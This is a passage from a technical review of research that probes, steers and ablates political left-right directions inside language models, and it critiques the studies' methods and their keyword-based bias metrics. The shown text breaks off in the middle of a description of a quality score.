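where *r* is its rank correlation within each party. A probe that detected party and otherwise ordered the members at random would score 0.75. A score of 0.85 corresponds to *r* = 0.4. The probes therefore seem to capture more than party, but they order Democrats among Democrats, and Republicans among Republicans, much less accurately than the headline figure suggests.

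The politician's name is another possible explanation. *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Nourji, 2026), a Brown University thesis, repeated the experiment on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and added a nonpolitical prompt that asked the model to write the politician's name backwards. The best heads still reached 0.771, 0.682 and 0.692, respectively, compared with 0.854, 0.881 and 0.833 for the political prompt. Apparently, when a model processes a well-known senator's name, its activations carry much of what it has learned about her, even if the task has nothing to do with politics.

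A direction that separates famous Democrats from famous Republicans may not be useful for reducing political leaning. Users who ask about rent control usually don't mention a politician, and the direction may have little to do with how the model writes about that topic.

Kim and colleagues applied the probes they had trained on politicians, without retraining them, to 400 American news outlets. The prompt asked for a statement from a news source and began the answer with the outlet's name. They compared the probes' predictions with ratings by Ad Fontes Media, whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score individual articles. The rank correlations were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna. News outlets have no DW-NOMINATE scores, so the probes cannot just be recovering memorised ones. But outlets such as Fox News have political reputations, and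 the probes may be detecting those.

Text that mentions neither politicians nor outlets would provide better evidence. Kim and colleagues ran their probes over essays on topics such as abortion and immigration, one token at a time. The readings moved left when Mistral wrote about a woman's right to make decisions about her body, and right when it described abortion as the intentional ending of a human life. They inspected these readings by eye and left a systematic test for later. *Ideology as a Problem* (2026) comes closer to such a test. In Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the activations for left, centre and right texts about the economy and globalisation fell roughly in that order along the main direction of variation. If the models only sorted text into two camps, there would be no particular reason to expect the centre texts to fall in the middle.

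This is fairly good evidence that the models contain a graded left-right direction, at least for American politics, but it gives no reason yet to think that they use it.

### Reading a direction and steering along it

An accurate probe may be useless for steering, as the tests on utility in the last section showed. *Representation Without Control* (2026) therefore treats reading and steering together as a stricter test than either alone.

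Kim and colleagues used their probes' weights as control vectors and added them to the most predictive attention heads at every token, with the scaling that Li and colleagues had used for truthfulness. (Li's team got better results from the difference of means than from probe weights, so probe weights may not have been the strongest choice.) Three models wrote essays on nine issues by completing the sentence "Regarding [issue], I believe that". Kim's team tried seven steering strengths from −30 to +30 and six numbers of heads from 16 to 96, which produced 1,134 essays. GPT-4o rated each essay on a seven-point scale from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. On a sample of 21 essays, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating from ten politically mixed human raters.

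Without steering, all three models averaged on the liberal side of the midpoint. Positive steering strengths moved the essays to the right and negative ones moved them to the left. The correlation between strength and rated slant was 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna, so steering shifts the average slant, but its strength poorly predicts the slant of any single essay from Mistral or Vicuna. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on free speech and trust in science, perhaps because opinions on the last two topics vary less.

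Ratings can miss some of the ways steering changes the essays. When steered to the right on same-sex marriage, Llama 2 wrote that everyone should be able to marry the person of their choice regardless of gender, and then that marriage should be between a man and a woman. A rater could reasonably place that essay near the middle, but it contradicts itself rather than taking a moderate position. Asked about a 2024 law promoting nuclear power, which was too recent to be in its training data, the model supported the law whether it was steered left or right. The left-leaning version stressed climate and disadvantaged communities, while the right-leaning one stressed security and dependence on Russia and China. Steering changed the model's reasons but not its conclusion, and a measure that only records agreement or disagreement would miss that change.

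Beyond a steering strength of 30 in either direction, fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent. At −50, Mistral kept repeating that people "are not able to work".

In a follow-up test, Kim and colleagues steered Llama 2 only in its first 21 layers, and then only in layers 22 to 32. The correlation with rated slant was 0.540 in the first case and −0.022 in the second. Yet some late heads are excellent predictors, including one in layer 26 whose score of 0.840 was among the model's ten best. The late heads may reflect a slant that earlier layers have already set. Steering so late may also leave too few layers for the change to take effect, or too few of the steered heads may have been in the late layers. Whatever the reason, a researcher who chose a head by probe accuracy alone could easily have picked one that has no effect on slant when steered.

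The zero point of the probes is also unreliable. When the three models wrote ordinary essays about the nine issues, the average reading was slightly conservative for each, and Mistral's was the most conservative at 0.143. GPT-4o rated the same models' unsteered statements as liberal-leaning. The two sets of prompts differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to assume that a reading of zero means political neutrality.

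According to Nourji, later work by Zhang found that a direction learned this way helped detect bias but did not help simulate how people vote.

### Four directions instead of one

DW-NOMINATE's first dimension works well for Congress because American legislators' positions on different issues tend to be correlated. A senator's view on taxes, for example, is a good guide to her view on abortion. Ordinary people are less consistent. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) scored the political positions in three collections of real chatbot conversations and found a correlation of only 0.21 to 0.36 between economic and social positions. A control vector learned from legislators could therefore shift opinions on several issues when a user has asked about only one.

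Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, split left and right into four dimensions, which they borrowed from an online quiz called 8values:

- economic: equality (left) against markets (right)
- diplomatic: the globe against the nation
- civil: liberty against authority
- social: progress against tradition

For training data, they collected 970 headlines from AllSides, a website that compares American news coverage, and had GPT-4o comment on each event from the left and from the right, with prompts that specified the side to take and the concept to support. This gave about 10,000 statements on 17 topics. They then extracted directions from eight open models using three methods described in the last section: a difference of means, principal component analysis and a linear probe. The table gives the percentage of new statements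 that each method classified correctly. Every figure is an average over the four dimensions at the best layer for each, so the figures are somewhat inflated. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Difference of means | Principal components | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 75 | 53 | 93 |
| Llama 3 3B | 74 | 53 | 95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Gemma 1B | 64 | 50 | 92 |
| Gemma 7B | 87 | 66 | 95 |
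| Qwen3 4B | 81 | 61 | 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 54 | 95 |

Probes did well on all eight models, while principal components were close to guessing on four. Hu and colleagues attribute this to principal component analysis not using labels. Their classification rule may be a simpler explanation. For the first two methods, they classified a statement by whether its position along the direction was positive or negative. In the toy model, the average left-wing statement sits at 3 and the average right-wing one at 1. Both are positive, so this rule would call both left-wing and be right half the time, even though the direction separates them. Real activations usually share a large offset, so some of the low scores may reflect a badly placed threshold. The threshold cannot fully explain the probe's advantage, though, because in *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) the probe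 also did better on a measure that needs no threshold. It placed a Republican's tweet to the right of a Democrat's 94.5% of the time, against 71.5% for the difference of means.

All of Hu's statements came from GPT-4o, so a probe might learn little more than how GPT-4o imitates each side. The researchers therefore also tested the probes on items based on the 8values quiz and an AllSides questionnaire. A probe trained on a single left-right axis had done nearly as well as the four separate ones on the original statements, but its accuracy dropped on the new items, while the four stayed accurate. This is the paper's best argument for using several directions. In all eight models, probes did worst on the civil dimension. This is unsurprising because the dimension includes both abortion and guns, and American liberals usually want less state control over abortion and more over guns.

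### Equality and authority

Hu and colleagues used cosine similarity to test whether the directions were separate. For two directions *u* and *v* of length one, cosine similarity is *u* · *v*, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It also measures the side effect of steering, because moving an activation by one unit along *u* moves it by *u* · *v* along *v*.

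In layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the principal-component directions for economic equality and civil authority had a similarity of 0.85. Steering the model toward equality at that layer would have pushed it almost as strongly toward authority, moving it left on economics but right on civil liberties. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to −0.17.

Hu and colleagues describe this as their method disentangling the two concepts. But they used the same method at both layers, so the change was in the model's activations. It is also unclear whether the early overlap is political. Activations for left and right statements nearly coincide in the early layers, so the analysis could be picking up a difference unrelated to politics. The researchers' list of concepts also gives "regulation" as an example of both economic equality and civil authority, so the early layers may simply represent that both sets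 of statements are about government control. Whatever the cause, the finding is a reason for caution about steering in early layers, since two directions that look distinct in late layers can be almost the same in early ones.

Some overlap seems to reflect political views that people hold together. In layer 20 of the same model, activations for pro-market statements mixed with those for civil liberty, and libertarians support both. Models may also be harder to move on some axes than on others. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) gave models the 8values questions with politically framed prompts, and the answers moved much less on the diplomatic axis than on the other three.

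Hu and colleagues then steered Mistral across its middle layers and asked it whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth. Without steering, the answer gave arguments on both sides, so it already met the withholding standard. Steering left produced an answer that disputed the premise. Steering right at strength 2 produced "That's absolutely right!" and praise for inheritance. The sentences were already muddled at strength 1.5, and at 2.5 the answer was a string of phrases such as "fully support agree agree". The usable range was evidently narrow, but one question is not enough to show how narrow.

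The steering used principal-component directions, the same kind that had classified Mistral's statements little better than chance. The steering vectors came from slightly different prompts, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the result complements Kim's finding that late attention heads predicted well but using them did not steer the model.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues gave Mistral a prompt about higher taxes on the rich and used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer directly into next-token probabilities. When they steered the model to the right, the most likely tokens in its late layers included "negative", but in the last two layers "subject" replaced it, as in "this is a subjective question". They interpret this as a hidden opinion that the model declines to express. That goes a bit far, since the conversion is designed for the final layer and is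 only a rough guide to earlier ones. The result does suggest that training a model to withhold opinions can hide a control vector's effect from evaluations of finished answers. Steering failed on some topics, including healthcare, which the researchers suspect is partly due to their American news data.

### Outside American politics

Kim and colleagues also tested their congressional probes on 411 political parties from other countries, using left-right scores that the Manifesto Project derives from party programmes. The overall rank correlation was 0.531. It was 0.920 for New Zealand, 0.916 for Australia and 0.845 for the United Kingdom, but weak in some countries and negative in others. In countries where the correlation is negative, a control vector that moves a model toward the American right would, if it had any effect, move it toward what people there call the left.

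Nourji trained new probes for the European Parliament on 695 members who served between 1999 and 2004. Their scores come from an analysis of votes similar to DW-NOMINATE, with left-right position as the first dimension and support for European integration as the second. The best heads reached 0.415 in Llama 2, 0.667 in Llama 3.1 and 0.458 in Qwen 2.5, far below the American figures. Probes for the Congresses of the same years scored between 0.798 and 0.874, so the age of the data does not explain the gap. Nourji suggests that English-language text mentions most of these politicians less often and that the European left-right dimension may not match the American one, but does not distinguish between these explanations.

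The heads that worked best for Europe were mostly the ones that worked best for America. When all the heads are ranked by accuracy, the American and European rankings have correlations of 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 when one of the rankings is for the backwards-spelling task. This suggests that the models handle American and European politics in the same heads. They could still use different directions, because one head's activation has more than a hundred dimensions, and two directions within it can be at right angles. Applying the American probes to the European politicians would have tested this more directly.

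### When the model takes a side

The discussion so far depends on the assumption that a direction keeps its meaning from one conversation to the next. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) tested this by telling eight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or as a conservative Republican. Under each instruction, they recorded activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes, such as good-bad and soft-hard, from pairs of opposite words.

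In Llama 3.1 8B with no instruction, a word's position between liberal and conservative was almost unrelated to its position between good and bad (correlation 0.02). With the liberal persona, words nearer the liberal end were also nearer the good end (0.75), while with the conservative persona, words nearer the conservative end were nearer the good end (0.79). Other axes also shifted. For example, "hard" lined up with "good" under the conservative persona but not under the liberal one. The changes were very similar across the eight models, and they resembled the differences between simple word models that the researchers trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

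Steering a model along one axis can also change its judgments on others. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed activations along one axis while the model judged words on a different one, for all 1,056 ordered pairs of axes. The similarity between the two axes predicted how much the push changed those judgments, and predicted it best when measured under the persona the model was using. For the conservative persona, the correlation between similarity and change was 0.74 with that persona's own axes and 0.57 with the liberal persona's. A push toward "conservative" might therefore also make the model judge things more favourably in one conversation and less favourably in another. The test covered one-word judgments and a push at a single token, so the size of the effect in full answers is unknown.

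The researchers also trained probes for truth and morality on the model without a persona, using uncontroversial examples such as the genre of a well-known film. The probes were 94% to 99% accurate on new examples of the same kind, and nearly all of them stayed accurate under both personas. On contested claims, their readings depended on the persona. For moral stances that conservatives typically hold, the median probability of "acceptable" from three kinds of probe ranged from 3% to 21% when the model played a liberal, and from 67% to 97% when it played a conservative. Because the probes were fixed, the model's activations for the same sentences must have changed. A control vector is also fixed, so a developer who calibrates one on a model without a persona would have to test it again for each role that users can give the model.

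## Does removing the political direction leave a neutral model?

Ablating the political direction did not make the toy model neutral, and it has had mixed results in a real one. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) describes Tam's own earlier attempt with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Ablation could neutralise partisan text, but it sometimes left a lean to one side. Pushing the model toward one side sometimes produced text that favoured the opposite side.

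### A partisan axis from tweets

To find the political direction, Tam ran 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress through the model, recorded the residual stream at all 32 layers, and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell Republicans' tweets from Democrats'. She chose to steer at layer 18. The probe at the last layer did slightly better, but a change made there has no later layers through which to affect the text. Around layer 14, the direction had only begun to stabilise.

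This probe, from the last section, placed a Republican's tweet to the right of a Democrat's 94.5% of the time, against 71.5% for the difference of means. This measure is the area under the curve (AUC), and guessing would give 50%. The probe scored 93.5% on tweets left out of its training. She takes the gap between the two methods as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. The gap could also mean that the difference of means contains variation in topic or style, which a probe learns to subtract, as it did in the toy model.

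When asked outright which party a tweet came from, the model was right 64.4% of the time. Accuracy and AUC measure different things, and many tweets contain nothing partisan, but the model's activations evidently carry more partisan information than its answers do.

### What ablation left behind

The model then completed 150 unfinished sentences on contested issues such as health care and taxes, with the probe's direction ablated and, separately, with its activations pushed left or right by 15% to 30% of their length.

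Some completions from the ablated model were neutral, but others took a political side. "Bernie Sanders represents" was completed with "Vermont in the U.S. Senate", and a sentence about a $15 minimum wage mentioned both higher incomes and possible job losses. However, one completion described Medicare for All, a proposal for public health insurance that covers everyone, as "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", which is a conservative argument. Another made the liberal argument that repealing Obamacare would lead to a public health crisis.

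Tam had three explanations for the remaining lean, and all of them could be true at once. First, the model may lean left because of its training text or the preferences of the people who rated its answers. That lean would be spread across the weights rather than contained in a single axis. Second, partisanship may occupy several dimensions, of which the probe found only the main one. Third, ablation may remove the partisan signal at layer 18, but later layers may rebuild it from other information in the activation. The first explanation cannot account for the conservative answer on Medicare for All, while the other two could produce a lean in either direction.

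Zero on this axis may also not be the political midpoint, as the toy model illustrated. Her formula for a score is *s* = *h* · *ω*, where *h* is the activation and *ω* is the probe's direction. It doesn't subtract an average first, so ablation sets the score to zero. Zero looks about right as a midpoint for tweets, since Democrats' tweets average −0.086 and Republicans' average 0.080. But in Tam's later paper, the same model's activations for 84 prompts had an average score of 0.169, even though the answers it then wrote were balanced. Ablation would move those activations left by 0.169 on average, slightly more than the distance between the average Democratic tweet and the average Republican one. This might help explain the ablated text that leaned left, though not the sentence about Medicare for All.

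It is hard to tell how much ablation changed the text, because the published examples set each ablated completion beside a left and a right one but not an unsteered one. Nobody scored the outputs either, so there is no figure for how often ablation worked, only patterns that she describes and illustrates. Judging slant by reading the completions can also be wrong. She lists a prompt about packing the Supreme Court (adding seats to change its majority) among those that stayed left-leaning, but the ablated completion in her examples calls packing "a disaster for American democracy", which in 2020 was mainly a Republican argument.

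### Invented quotations and reversed stances

Pushing activations along the axis had more obvious effects. On some prompts it reversed the model's stance. Completions described Medicare for All as "more equitable and effective" after a push to the left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. On other prompts the stance stayed the same, and only the vocabulary and the kind of authority cited changed. Completions opposed repealing Obamacare in both directions, with one quoting a Democratic senator and the other citing medical charities.

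For anyone hoping to correct a left lean by steering right, the most worrying effect is that the model invented quotations from real people. With a rightward push of 15%, the smallest in the experiment, it attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks a prediction that Medicare for All would raise taxes by 20% to 30%. Leftward pushes produced invented statements by Anthony Fauci and the Democratic senator Debbie Stabenow, among others. Most of the speakers belong to the side the model was steered toward, but the researcher could find no source for the quotations. Such errors are harder to spot than a change of tone. Steering may not be the only cause. The ablated sentence on court packing also came with an invented byline that included a date and time, and a model that continues a sentence fragment may imitate news articles even without steering.

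Steering the model left or right sometimes produced roughly the opposing party's position. When steered left on court packing, the model wrote that Barack Obama had called it a "grave threat" to democracy. When steered right, it called packing "a power grab by Trump" and argued that a law setting the number of justices at 13 would be constitutional.

She also steered the model on five questions with no explicit political content. Asked where in the United States to move, the model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Asked about the American Dream, it mentioned the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered one way and a conservative podcast when steered the other. The answers about home energy hardly changed. She says the same of the answers about which car to buy, although the leftward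 one recommended a Honda CR-V and the rightward one began with a Tesla and a Prius. With only one pair of answers per question, ordinary variation between runs could explain some of these differences. Still, the answers about where to move suggest that a political control vector can alter advice that few people would think to check for political leaning.

### Before and after alignment training

In a later paper, Tam examines how training shaped the partisan axis. Llama 3.1 8B has a base version, trained only to predict text, and an Instruct version, trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. She gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences and measured their activations along the probe's direction at layer 18.

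The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253, and it often argued for one side, though not always the same one. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people". The Instruct model's scores ranged only from −0.011 to 0.388, and it answered the political prompts with balanced summaries. The researcher concludes that training narrowed the model's range along the partisan axis without removing the axis.

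The comparison has some weaknesses. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores have no clear political meaning, because the probe comes from the Instruct model. The prompt format may also explain part of the narrowing. The Instruct model's answers read like chat replies, and if its prompts ended with the standard chat-format markers, every activation would have come from the same closing token, which alone would make the scores more alike.

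A sparse autoencoder helped explain why balanced answers scored 0.169. This network rewrites each activation as a constant plus a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Features contributed 0.041 of the score, and about four-fifths of that came from a single feature that responds to format. The tweets that activated this feature most covered subjects from fentanyl to civil rights, but they had numbered points, citations and formal language in common. Of the top 20, 18 came from Republicans. The "partisan" axis therefore partly measures a formal style that Republicans used more often in this collection, and removing the axis would also remove some of that style.

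Most of the rest, 0.114, came from the constant. Tam interprets the constant as the average position of the tweets, but her other figures put the average at −0.086 for Democrats' tweets and 0.080 for Republicans', and no mixture of the two can average 0.114. The mismatch could arise if someone subtracted an average from the tweets' scores but not from the prompts' scores. If so, the average Democratic tweet would really be at 0.028, and ablation would put every answer to the left of it.

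Five other features had recognisable political content, such as attacks on the Biden administration or progressive advocacy. They were active on a few prompts in the base model but on none of the 84 in the Instruct model. She then added single features to the activations of both models. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", but the Instruct model still described them in neutral terms. At the highest strength, adding this feature moved the score by 1.46, nearly nine times the gap between the two parties' average tweets. Ablation removes only about 0.17, so it might barely change the text on prompts like these.

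Tam concludes that training severed the causal link between partisan directions and what the model writes. That claim is too strong, because her earlier pushes along the full axis did change the same model's text. The feature experiment covered only 12 prompts, and she again presents the outputs as examples without scoring them. Still, it suggests that pushing a model along a direction clearly present in its activations can fail to change its text. This would be a problem for developers who use a model's position along such a direction to predict how slanted its text will be.

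### One direction, three tasks

Even a direction that reliably changes essays may affect other political tasks differently. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) tested this on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using directions learned by Kim's method from politicians' names and voting scores. The steering strength α ranged from −30 (left) to +30 (right).

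In the first task, bias detection, the steered models labeled 240 one-sentence statements as leaning liberal or conservative. GPT-4o mini had generated the statements in the voices of 40 members of Congress, on six issues including abortion and military aid to Ukraine. At α = −30, Llama 2 labeled most of the statements conservative. At α = +30, it labeled the overwhelming majority liberal. Zhang compares this to a change of viewpoint, in which everything else looks further right to a model that has moved left.

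The table shows the correlation between steering strength and the average label for different numbers of steered attention heads. Negative values mean that a leftward push produced more "conservative" labels. (The paper's stated coding of the labels would reverse the sign, but its caption and its description of Llama 2 both support this reading.)

| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
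|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

Each correlation is calculated from only seven averages, one for each steering strength, so values between about −0.75 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance. A value near −1 means the labels shifted steadily, but not necessarily by much. Even so, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 clearly behaved differently. When steered left, Llama 3.1 usually called more statements liberal. Zhang suggests that this model merges its own ideology and its perception of bias into one dimension. A more mundane explanation is that steering left simply made the word "liberal" more likely.

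Steering changed how the model judged other people's text as well as the political position it expressed. A company that steers a model to make its answers more balanced, and also uses it to moderate posts or grade political text, could reduce slant in the answers while introducing slant into the moderation or grading.

In the second task, the models played a liberal or a conservative and chose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Zhang kept α between −20 and +20 because stronger steering often produced incoherent text. In all three models, the liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of steering. The conservative persona was less stable. Steering to the right produced more votes for Trump in Llama 3.1 but more votes for Biden in Llama 2.

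In a master's thesis of the same title, Zhang (2026) considers several reasons for this. The model's votes may depend on what it has learned about the candidates, apart from ideology. The instruction to answer as a liberal may already have moved the activations so far that the control vector adds little. Or training may have rewarded a friendly, cooperative tone that sounds closer to the centre-left in American politics. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. The second seems the simplest for the liberal persona, since a simulated liberal who votes for Biden is following the prompt, but it does not explain why Llama 2 moved the wrong way.

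The third task is the closest to reducing political leaning. Llama 2 was asked to rewrite the 240 statements in neutral language, and GPT-5 rated the slant of the results. The model did best without steering. For example, it rewrote a statement about transgender students to describe a balance between privacy and inclusion. Steered left, it added a reference to "systemic oppression" despite the instruction to be neutral. Steered right, it emphasised individuals' privacy and then became incoherent. GPT-5's ratings shifted in the direction of the steering.

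Zhang found this difference between the sides more generally in the rewriting task, where leftward steering produced fluent progressive text and rightward steering often damaged fluency. In bias detection, leftward steering had the weaker effect. The rewriting result matters more here because correcting a model that leans left requires a push to the right. However, the experiment used only strengths of −30, 0 and +30, so it could not test Zhang's proposal that a gentle push might help a model remove bias.

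The thesis also suggests that the direction contains much more than policy positions. Zhang applied it to the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, using 550 official portraits of members of Congress. The average reading for a portrait correlated at 0.54 with the member's voting score. The model may have recognised some of the faces, but on stock photographs the readings also tended toward "liberal" for crowds and public transport and toward "conservative" for cattle and cowboys. The stock photographs are selected examples, but their readings fit what happened when Llama recommended cities to move to. Ablating such a direction could remove cultural associations as well as political opinions.

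### Would several directions work better?

If partisanship occupies several dimensions, as one of the explanations for the uneven ablations supposes, a method that controls all of them at once should do better than a single vector. A conceptor is one such method. It is a filter that keeps the directions along which a set of activations varies a lot and shrinks the others toward the average. Let *c* be the average activation and *u*₁, *u*₂, … the main directions of variation, with variances *r*₁, *r*₂, …. The filter replaces *h* with

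*h*′ = *c* + Σ *g*ⱼ (*u*ⱼ · (*h* − *c*)) *u*ⱼ, where *g*ⱼ = *r*ⱼ / (*r*ⱼ + λ).

With λ = 1, a direction with variance 9 keeps 90% of its deviation from the average, while one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, compared conceptors with simpler methods on five open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 200 political statements and tried to make its responses express each statement's existing lean more strongly, rather than make them neutral. GPT-6 Luna judged each steered response against an unsteered one without being told which was which. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the steered response won, with ties counted as losses.

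| Method | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Full conceptor | 40.2 | 32.5 |
| Conceptor with one direction | 41.3 | 34.8 |
| Adding the difference of means | 13.7 | 10.7 |
| Adding the average of both sides | 15.4 | 11.7 |
| Stretching along the difference of means | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Asking for a stronger statement | 75.8 | 67.9 |

Conceptors easily beat the other steering methods on both political targets. But the version with a single direction did at least as well as the full one, so the extra dimensions cannot explain the advantage. The comparison also disadvantages plain addition, because it adds the same vector whether the statement leans left or right. Adding the average activation across both sides, which is not meant to separate left from right, did slightly better than adding the difference between the two sides' averages. This suggests that the difference vector had little political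 effect at the strength used.

The conceptor's advantage may come partly from a general push toward emphatic writing. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues fitted this filter to activations recorded just before the model would write a strengthened response, and it pulls every activation toward the average of the recorded ones. The conceptor also won about half of the comparisons on positive and negative reviews and on statements about depression or wellbeing, which is consistent with this explanation.

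Results with conceptors also depend heavily on the settings. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) compared many configurations on Gemma 2 2B, varying which part of the layer to steer, which tokens to steer, and how to combine the filtered activation with the original. For political leaning, the highest win ratio was 0.74, while the medians for the design choices ranged from 0.38 to 0.52.

Removing several directions would be a better test of whether removing a subspace can make a model neutral, but the evidence here measures overlap between directions, not the text the model produces. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how much the 20 leading directions for political leaning overlapped with the 20 for sentiment and the 20 for depression. Removing the political directions would remove 3.5% to 18.2% of the squared length of the others, depending on the model and the concept. Two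 random sets of 20 directions in these models would overlap by about 1% or less, so ablating more of the political subspace would probably also affect how the model expresses emotion.

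## Has steering toward the centre lowered measured leaning?

Most of the experiments so far pushed models left or right to see the effect. Zhang's rewriting task came closest to an attempt at neutrality, and Llama 2 did best on it without steering. A group led from Macquarie University has since used control vectors specifically to reduce leaning. Its first paper reports a reduction of about half in the best case, and its second reports about two-thirds. Measured leaning has therefore fallen, but the measures can fall for reasons unrelated to politics, and some of the published details are inconsistent.

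### Opposed pairs and five layers

In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) used two open models with 7 billion parameters, one from Mistral and one from DeepSeek. They turned the statements of the Political Compass Test into pairs of opposing prompts in languages including English, Urdu and Punjabi. To ensure that the prompts in each pair differed, they computed a sentence embedding for each prompt (a list of numbers that summarises its meaning) and kept only pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.15.

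That filter may have done some harm, because two opposed statements about abortion share a subject and so usually have similar embeddings. Pairs that score below 0.15 are more likely to concern different subjects, in which case the difference between them reflects topic as well as politics. Panickssery's pairs avoided this problem because they differed by a single letter.

The researchers then recorded activations at layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two sides apart. They scaled each probe's weights to length one and used the result as that layer's control vector. They checked that every vector pointed toward the same side, the left in their example.

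They applied these vectors in two ways. The first adds a single vector at its own layer. The second, an ensemble, averages the five vectors and adds the result at all five layers. Each layer's weight in the average depends on a quality score,

*q* = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × min(separation/2, 1),

where accuracy is the share of prompts that the probe classifies correctly, and separation is the distance between the two groups' averages along the vector, in standard deviations. A layer with an accuracy of 0.9 and a separation of 1.5 gets 0.54 + 0.30 = 0.84. In both methods, the steering strength was 1.0.

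The weighting probably made little difference. Activations in these models have 4,096 numbers, and a probe with that many parameters can easily separate a few dozen prompts perfectly. The paper does not describe measuring accuracy on new prompts, and without that step every layer would have scored about the same.

The averaging is a bigger concern. The idea comes from *Shifting Perspectives* (2025), which averaged vectors for different social biases, such as age, race and gender. Nadeem's team instead averaged vectors from different layers, and Hu's results suggest that a direction can mean different things in different layers. The ensemble also steers much more strongly. Because the residual stream carries each addition forward, an activation can have received five units of the ensemble vector by layer 24, compared with one unit when a single vector is used. A fair comparison would have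 added the same total with both methods.

The table shows the reported reductions in bias score.

| Method | Social prompts | Economic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Single vector | under 5% | 28% to 30% |
| Ensemble | about 50% | under 5% |

The single vector did best at layer 16. Both successful combinations peaked at a strength of 1.0, the value Nadeem and colleagues had chosen in preliminary tuning. They describe the two methods as complementary but don't explain why an ensemble that halves social bias barely reduces economic bias.

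### Counting partisan words

The bias score comes from counting keywords. If *n*₁ is the number of progressive or left-leaning keywords in an answer and *n*₂ the number of conservative or right-leaning ones, the score is

(*n*₁ − *n*₂)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂),

which runs from −1 to 1. An answer with no keywords scores 0. Each list has six or seven entries. The progressive list includes "equality", "rights" and "fair", and the conservative one includes "traditional", "moral" and "stability". On the economic axis, "regulation" and "exploitation" count as left, while "growth" and "competition" count as right.

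An answer with three progressive words and one conservative word scores (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. An answer with one progressive word and no conservative ones scores 1, so it counts as twice as biased. An evasive answer with no keywords scores 0, so it counts as unbiased. The score also doesn't measure how an answer uses the keywords, as these invented answers show.

| Answer | Score | Position taken |
|---|---|---|
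| Regulation and intervention make everyone poorer. | 1 (fully left) | right |
| Capitalism and its endless growth are ruining the planet. | −1 (fully right) | left |
| The state should take over every bank. | 0 | left |
| That depends on many factors. | 0 | none |

The experiment capped answers at 100 tokens, and few answers of that length will contain more than one or two words from such short lists. Most scores would then be 1, 0 or −1, and the average would depend mainly on how many answers contain a keyword. If ten answers each contain the word "rights" once, and steering replaces it with "freedoms" in five of them, the average falls from 1 to 0.5, a 50% reduction, even though the position expressed in each answer is unchanged.

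Another problem is that the formula for the reduction ignores the sign of the score and subtracts only its size after steering from its size before. An answer that moves from 0.5 to −0.5 counts as unchanged, and one that moves from 1 to −0.5 counts as an improvement, even though both switch sides. The overall figure also averages in a sentiment-based measure that the paper does not define, so a change of tone might count as a reduction in bias.

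Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that keyword lists can miss subtle bias, and they call for human evaluation. A model judge would also improve on keyword lists. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), for example, uses a judge that reads the whole answer and places it between a left-wing and a right-wing reference text.

Even with a better measure, the experiment would need a control. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) compares its bias direction with a random direction at the same strength. Neither Macquarie paper reports such a comparison, and without it we can't tell how much of the 50% depended on the vector being political.

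Vectors built for other purposes can shift political answers. In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues steered models along directions for emotions and gave them the questionnaire that German voters use to compare parties. Positive emotions pushed Mistral 7B's answers to the left and negative ones pushed them to the right. Yet the ranking of the parties closest to the model stayed essentially the same in all 84 steered conditions, so whether the steering appears effective depends on whether one measures policy answers or party matches. The other two models were hardly testable because Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B were locked into one answer on 89% and 95% of the items, respectively.

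### A quality score that a stock phrase can pass

To check that steering had not damaged the text, Nadeem's team scored every answer for quality. The score starts at 1 and loses

- 0.3 if the answer has fewer than 10 words, or 0.2 if it has more than 200
- 0.3 if fewer than 60% of its words are distinct
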